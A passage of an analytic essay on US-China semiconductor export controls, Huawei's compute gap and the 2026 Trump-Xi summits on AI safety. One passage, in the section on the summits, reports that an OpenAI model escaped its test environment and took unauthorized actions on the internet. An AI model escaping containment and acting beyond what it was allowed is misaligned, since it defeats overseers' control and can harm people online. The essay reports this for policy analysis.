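"Silicon Triangle" supported continuing to sell China most kinds of chips, but not advanced ones. It was more concerned about sales of the machines, parts and materials that China needed to make its own chips. With those, China might eventually be able to do without the foreign suppliers it still needed as long as it bought chips.

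Enforcement was weak, and at times the Commerce Department's export control bureau had only two officers in China to check how buyers used American technology. "Silicon Triangle" recommended giving the bureau more money and having it assume that a Chinese buyer would divert any sensitive product that could be diverted. It also recommended extending the bureau's blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies and to Chinese makers of chip equipment.

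The most disputed proposal was about older chips. The industry labels generations of chips in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. The 2022 rules covered equipment for logic chips of 16nm or smaller. Chips of around 28nm are much more common and are used in cars, household electronics and many advanced weapons. The editors feared that subsidized Chinese factories would sell such chips below cost until competitors gave up, leaving the United States dependent on China. At the launch, Matthew Turpin, a former White House official who co-wrote the chapter on the subject, added that dumping would also deprive those competitors of the revenue they needed for research.

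One remedy was to restrict imports of Chinese chips, lightly at first and then more tightly on a published schedule, so that companies building American factories could count on protection. Some members also wanted to stop selling China the machines that print 28nm circuits. China already had many of them, but these members argued that blocking further sales could still keep it from making enough cheap chips to flood the market. Western equipment makers would lose more sales than under the existing rules.

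The import limits respond to a familiar trade problem. The equipment ban is harder to justify on security grounds, and the editors admitted that the group was not unanimous. A majority of members thought it better, in such a fast-moving sector, "to be more exclusionary rather than less." The editors defended the ban by writing that "what is economic today could become security tomorrow," an argument that could justify controls on almost any industry. The group had moved a long way from the targeted risk management of 2020.

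The report contains little about AI itself. Its recommendations mention AI only once, in a proposal to fund AI-assisted chip design, although Wong listed it at the launch among the technologies that depend on chips. But the advanced chips that the editors wanted to withhold from China include the ones AI developers most need.

### Would new American factories endanger Taiwan?

Some people in Taiwan and the United States believe that chip factories give the island a "silicon shield." On this view, China hesitates to attack because a war would cut off chips it needs, and the United States has a strong reason to defend Taiwan because it needs those chips too. New factories in Arizona could weaken the American reason to defend Taiwan, but would do little to change China's reasons for not attacking.

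The editors doubted that the "silicon shield" would protect Taiwan much. They believed that chips would not matter much in Beijing's decision whether to attack, which would depend on far larger political goals. They also wrote that shared values and regional security, not chip supply, should determine whether the United States fought. They proposed judging their policy by whether access to Taiwan's chips had stopped being a significant factor in the American decision. Under that policy, chipmakers would spread their factories across several regions, and Washington would make a strong commitment to help defend the island.

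McCallion (2022) had also argued, in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, that Washington should not go to war over chips. He thought China could not simply capture the industry, because the factories would stop working without supplies from the United States and its allies. This supports the editors' view that the factories would be of little value to an invader.

Their answer about Washington is weaker because it concerns what should motivate an American president, not what will. In a Fox News interview broadcast two days before the launch, Trump, then out of office, declined to say whether the United States should help defend Taiwan and complained that Taiwan "took our business away" (Taipei Times, 2023). A president who thinks this way may well care less about Taiwan once Arizona can supply the chips. The risk is limited for now, since the editors expected the United States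 to remain heavily dependent on foreign chips even if their plan worked, but it would grow if most advanced production moved to the United States.

The editors' view of Beijing also contains a tension. They played down the influence of chips on Beijing's decision about whether to attack Taiwan, then proposed using China's reliance on foreign chip technology to deter aggression, including such an attack. Perhaps a threatened cutoff could add to other pressures without being decisive. But each control Washington imposes in peacetime leaves it with less to threaten in a crisis.

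### Do export controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The argument against broad controls is that they create the competitor they are meant to prevent. In *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, Hsu and Reynolds (2024) pointed to 2015, when Washington stopped sales of Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers. A year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built without American chips. Nvidia's chief executive said that the newer controls had given his company two dozen Chinese competitors. Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, and Reynolds wanted to let China buy advanced AI chips under monitoring, while Taiwan and its allies kept the machines that make them. China would remain dependent, and Washington could end the sales if Beijing crossed a red line.

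The editors had already replied that Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway. In 2014, long before the controls, it had set a goal of meeting 70 percent of its chip needs at home by 2025. It had also made an estimated $180 billion available to its chip companies, and some Chinese factories were running parallel production lines, one with foreign machines and one with domestic ones. The editors saw little point in trying to reassure Beijing and called for "a new strategy of denial."

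The dates support the editors' view of Beijing's intentions, but controls can still speed up the work by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Some evidence suggests this is happening. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular AI models and beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside an AI system) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

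But a country can become more self-reliant and still have much less computing power than it would if it could buy chips freely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. So for the next few years, unrestricted sales would probably help Chinese AI developers more than the controls help Chinese chipmakers.

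### Factories and chip sales since 2023

The American factories have done better than first seemed likely. In June 2024 Hsu and Reynolds reported that rising costs and labor disputes had delayed TSMC's Arizona plant, and that the company had finished a newer project in Japan first. But TSMC began volume production in Arizona late that year, and by March 2025 it had raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, about four times the $40 billion it had announced while the group was meeting. Congress also adopted much of the tax policy the editors wanted. In July 2025 it restored immediate deductions for equipment and domestic research, and raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent.

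Policy on selling chips to China has been much less steady. The Commerce Department tightened the 2022 controls in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed slower chips to comply with them. Nvidia responded with a still weaker model, the H20. Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

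It then approved sales of the more powerful H200, against the editors' advice to prohibit advanced chips. Companies applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department licensed 879,868 from Nvidia and its rival AMD, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The licenses date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

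Few of the chips had arrived by mid-2026. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described continued scrutiny of the sales in both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter it reported on November 17, but its interim chief executive said then that shipments had stopped, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast. Beijing's scrutiny of chips that Washington was willing to sell fits the editors' view that Beijing wants self-reliance regardless of American policy.

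### Huawei and the gap in computing power

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. In processing power, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. If the chips that Washington licensed for China are about as fast as an H100 on average, they would match Huawei's entire output for the year.

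Shortages of two export-controlled goods hold Huawei back. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which keeps its factories several years behind TSMC. It also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts, and a teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This evidence supports the emphasis on manufacturing equipment in "Silicon Triangle" and the report's warning that controls work poorly when companies elsewhere can supply the same goods.

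Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems against 72 in a comparable Nvidia system. The Ascend may also be able to move as much data per dollar as Nvidia's chips, which matters more than raw speed for some uses. But Epoch AI considers Huawei's software much less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap in practice is probably wider than the gap in processing power.

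Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, runs on 170 megawatts of power and cost $6.4 billion. At its estimated 2026 rate, Nvidia produces that much computing power in less than a day and a half. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent.

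## 2024 to 2026: AI rivalry and the question of cooperation on AI risk

### The 2025 memo

Less than two years after "Silicon Triangle" called for a strategy of denial, the Task Force on U.S.-China Policy asked Washington to be more selective in limiting technology ties with China. In the March 2025 memo, Susan Shirk and Rick Waters wrote that Beijing had come to see the limits as a way to stifle China's growth rather than protect security. The memo recommended basing the limits on clearly defined risks, reviewing them regularly and keeping them in line with allies' interests.

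This is close to the targeted risk management of the 2020 technology report, but the memo gives no examples and never mentions semiconductors, although most of the debate over export controls was about them. Shirk and Waters also leave open whether Washington should negotiate over its technology restrictions at all, and call this one of the most complex questions in dealing with China.

On October 30, 2025, in Busan, South Korea, the Trump administration and China agreed to a one-year truce on export controls. According to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), China held back new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, and the United States held back its Affiliates Rule. That rule extended the American export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, as "Silicon Triangle" had recommended. Washington had therefore reconsidered a restriction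 as part of a bargain over minerals, not because the risk had changed.

Shirk and Waters wrote in the memo that no winning team would ignore 40 percent of the talent pool, yet visa limits and suspicion of joint research were discouraging Chinese science students from coming to the United States. They thought it was a good time to recruit these students because many young Chinese were unhappy with their prospects at home. They accepted that a very small number of Chinese nationals posed real security risks. They wanted to preserve the two countries' 1979 science and technology agreement and bring back the Fulbright exchange program in China.

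AI comes up only twice. In a passage on military risk, Shirk and Waters cited the November 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima, Peru. They described its result as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and took it as a sign that China might discuss other military risks. But the two presidents had affirmed something narrower, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either military could still use AI to detect an attack or advise a commander. The other mention is the phrase "AI risk mitigation" in a list of possible subjects for cooperation, along with debt, climate change and public health.

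The memo is not a consensus statement, and two of the members whose comments appear at the back had serious doubts about it. Elizabeth Economy called the recommendations sensible and largely achievable but wrong for this administration at this time. She wrote that Xi was putting hundreds of billions of dollars into science and technology while Trump had gutted American investment in the same fields. She wanted Trump to rebuild American strength before he met with Xi.

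Daniel Russel, a vice president of the Asia Society Policy Institute, agreed with many of the memo's warnings but doubted its premise that China's economic troubles had made Xi more willing to make a deal. He thought Xi saw the troubles as hardships to endure. Russel called it "naïve" to expect a deal on Washington's main concerns, and predicted that Xi would draw out the talks and offer modest concessions to buy time.

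Later events fit Russel's forecast fairly well. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and the first two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and an extension of the trade truce to January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The large disputes over technology remained. But Shirk and Waters had proposed moving step by step from trade to harder subjects rather than promising a grand bargain, and the AI talks of 2026 did grow out of the economic negotiations.

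### ChinaFile on surveillance and AI governance

ChinaFile has covered AI in more depth than the Task Force has. Its largest project on the subject was *State of Surveillance*, a 2020 investigation by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg. They collected about 76,000 public notices from 2004 to 2020 in which Chinese government bodies sought or reported purchases of surveillance equipment and services. The notices are useful because officials write them for suppliers, not foreign readers, and so describe in practical terms what a police force or county wants, including cameras with facial recognition. They are weaker evidence of what the equipment can do once installed.

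On June 12, 2026, four weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing, ChinaFile published *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, in which six contributors discussed whether either country had found good ways to govern AI. In April, the American company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release publicly. The editors thought this had frightened the Trump administration into opening talks with China.

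Chris Li, a Harvard fellow with a doctorate in biology, was cautiously optimistic about those talks. He conceded that Beijing might use them mainly to complain about export controls, and that neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping its promises. The only previous round of official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, had achieved little, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts had led the Chinese side.

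Li suggested starting with biological weapons. The two governments might agree to require safeguards in AI models, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA so that a terrorist could not simply buy dangerous genetic material. Biological weapons are a sensible place to start because cooperation on them depends less on trust than most arms control. A government that screens DNA orders protects its own people even if the other cheats.

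Lizzi C. Lee, an economist and journalist, thought such talks covered only the extreme risks, which she placed at the tip of a pyramid. She put questions of privacy, copyright and liability below them, and the effects of AI on jobs, inequality and human relationships at the base. She argued that the base might matter most in the long run, though governments had experimented with it least.

Her main evidence came from two Chinese labor cases. In Hangzhou, a company told a man who checked the quality of a language model's output that AI could now do much of his work. It offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused. A court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case in Beijing, an employer argued that AI had brought a "major change in objective circumstances," which would have helped justify a dismissal. The arbitrators disagreed, because the company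 had chosen to adopt AI and no outside event had forced it to.

Lawyers for Chinese companies told Lee that they now expected employers to consider retraining, reassignment or extra pay before dismissing anyone. Chinese legal scholars had gone further and proposed requiring a study of the effects on employment before any major use of AI. Lee thought the Communist Party would have to weigh innovation against the risk of unrest, particularly since AI was threatening the entry-level office jobs that many young people count on. The two rulings show Chinese institutions placing some of the cost of automation on employers, though they are not yet a settled policy.

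Emmie Hine, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum, also found useful ideas in China, in three draft AI laws that legal scholars had written in the hope of influencing legislators. The drafts differ on who should pay when AI causes harm:

- The China University of Political Science and Law would make the provider of an underlying model fully liable, along with the companies using it, if the provider knew or should have known about the misuse. Open-source models would have exemptions.
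- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would make providers prove that they were not at fault, and hold developers liable for specific failures such as inadequate safety testing.
- Nanjing University would divide liability among everyone involved, including users, according to their fault, their control over the system and their contribution to the harm.

The Academy's draft covers risks inside AI companies in the most detail. An employer that retaliated against a worker for reporting safety concerns would owe at least twelve months' wages. Companies offering AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, would have to let the user withdraw permission and stop the agent. Developers could train models on published works without asking permission, but would have to pay the authors and let them opt out.

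None of these drafts is law. Hine took them seriously because a similar scholars' draft in 2019 preceded China's 2021 privacy law, which resembled it in some respects, and because the professor who led that draft took part throughout the legislative process. One precedent only modestly supports a prediction about three competing drafts, as Hine seemed to recognize. She expected them at least to influence narrower rules.

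Another contributor was much less hopeful and saw power over AI concentrating in a few American hands. Anthropic had given access to Mythos to a small group of organizations and then to 150 more, but Chinese researchers had no legal way to use it. The contributor argued that Chinese AI companies depended on Silicon Valley for their vocabulary, their idea of what counts as advanced and, partly, models to copy, and that the gap was widening. The editors, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, had called the American lead narrow. The prediction that the public would lose access to the best models also looks wrong so far, since Anthropic released its powerful Fable model that summer. Washington restricted the release at first but soon lifted the restrictions.

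A contributor who had written about the many meanings of "artificial intelligence" rejected the idea of a single race, because facial recognition, drug discovery and chatbots are different technologies and the two countries are strong in different ones. The contributor argued that the real race between the governments is military, that most of the military uses do not exist yet, and that claims about who will first build a machine that surpasses humans are speculation. The contributor also observed that each country was regulating AI much as it had regulated the internet, China with dozens of documents and the United States mostly through existing law and the courts.

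The last of the six wrote about Chinese reactions to Mythos. Chinese officials had asked for access and failed to get it. They worried about attacks on Chinese networks. Chinese security companies such as 360 were already working on AI tools to find and exploit software flaws. The contributor hoped the danger would push both governments toward some basic safeguards.

The six comments differed mainly on this point. Being shut out of a powerful American model gives Beijing a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to build its own, and it can do both. Li and the writer on cybersecurity emphasized the reason to negotiate. The critic of concentration doubted that China could catch up soon. If it can't, Chinese officials would be more eager for talks, but Washington would have less reason to concede anything.

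### What the 2026 summits agreed on AI

Official talks were slow to take shape. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published the day Trump arrived in Beijing in May, argued that earlier dialogues had failed but a new one might succeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer during the visit that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking," and China announced a dialogue afterward. But it gave no timetable, and Washington did not immediately issue a matching statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

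Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign of weakness. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, and expected Washington to tighten its controls even if talks took place. On September 17, ChinaFile described the timing, participants and agenda of the planned dialogue as unsettled. By September 21, American and Chinese negotiators were discussing AI during their economic consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

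Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24. Two days later the governments announced they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The new term could cause confusion, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, while existing systems were already causing the incidents.

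In its introduction, ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credited the meeting with launching the AI dialogue but listed technology competition among the questions left unresolved. The two September Conversations included people who had worked on AI policy for years. Helen Toner, a member of the 2020 technology working group, and the technology analyst Paul Triolo contributed to the first. Alvin Wang Graylin, a former executive of the electronics company HTC, contributed to the second.

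Other experts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) cited analysts who thought the AI channel might matter more than the extension of the tariff truce. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (2026), Bresnick, Cooper and three colleagues were split on the summit as a whole.

The harshest criticism came from Jeffrey Prescott at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) noted that Trump had invited AI company heads to a state dinner for Xi but not to negotiate safeguards. The same week, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and took unauthorized actions on the internet. Prescott warned that people would remember the summit as a "fatal blunder" if a worse incident followed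 before governments acted.

Prescott also doubted that the channel was significant, suggesting it might mean only that Bessent and a Chinese vice premier would answer each other's calls in a crisis. He cited a *WIRED* report that a more formal version had neither Trump's approval nor a clear commitment from China. Two days before the state visit, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI.

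Prescott is persuasive about the lack of detail. Trump's dislike of regulation is a less serious obstacle to the channel itself, since two governments can warn each other about an accident without regulating anyone. The practical difficulty is that companies own the systems, so an American official cannot tell Beijing about an escaped AI agent unless the developer has noticed the escape and told Washington. A hotline therefore needs some domestic reporting rules, and Trump's attitude matters for those.

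On November 11, Bessent described a fuller plan in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Sharing test methods is one of the safer forms of cooperation, because a laboratory can explain how it checks a model for dangerous abilities without revealing how it built the model. Some tests are sensitive, though, especially those for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

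Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is a news aggregator, so its report of an agreement on guardrails needs better confirmation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) put more emphasis on how far apart the two leaders were.

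The dialogue now has a stated purpose and backing from both leaders, but few results so far. The dispute over chips could also disrupt it. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed there, expected the governments to seek easier successes in farm trade first. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

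### Unofficial talks and the Asia Society's part in them

Scholars and former officials discussed AI risk with Chinese counterparts well before their governments did. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of such discussions at think tanks and universities. Diplomats call these meetings Track II dialogues. Participants can explore ideas that officials are not ready to propose, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

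The Center does not appear to have run a Track II dialogue on AI safety, and there is no public record of one. This is a little surprising, given its joint climate work with Chinese experts in 2009. Its technology projects since 2018 have mostly brought Americans and their allies together to discuss China. Schell has not made AI a prominent subject either. In his foreword to the 2025 memo, he wrote about nationalism, autocracy and the upheaval in American policy, but not AI.

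The Society's other China unit, the Center for China Analysis, held webinars on generative AI in 2023. The two units share some contributors. Chris Li is an honorary fellow of the Center for China Analysis, according to his ChinaFile biography, and Neil Thomas, a fellow there, took part in both September Conversations.

Graylin's argument against treating AI as a race is also linked to the Center for China Analysis rather than the Center. He and Triolo argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that neither country could win an AI arms race, and that the greater danger was hostile groups using advanced AI, which the two governments could deal with better together. The argument is strong on terrorism and accidents, where American and Chinese interests largely coincide, but weaker on military AI. Each government has reason to fear what the other will build, and an agreement to share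 safety tests would not remove that fear.
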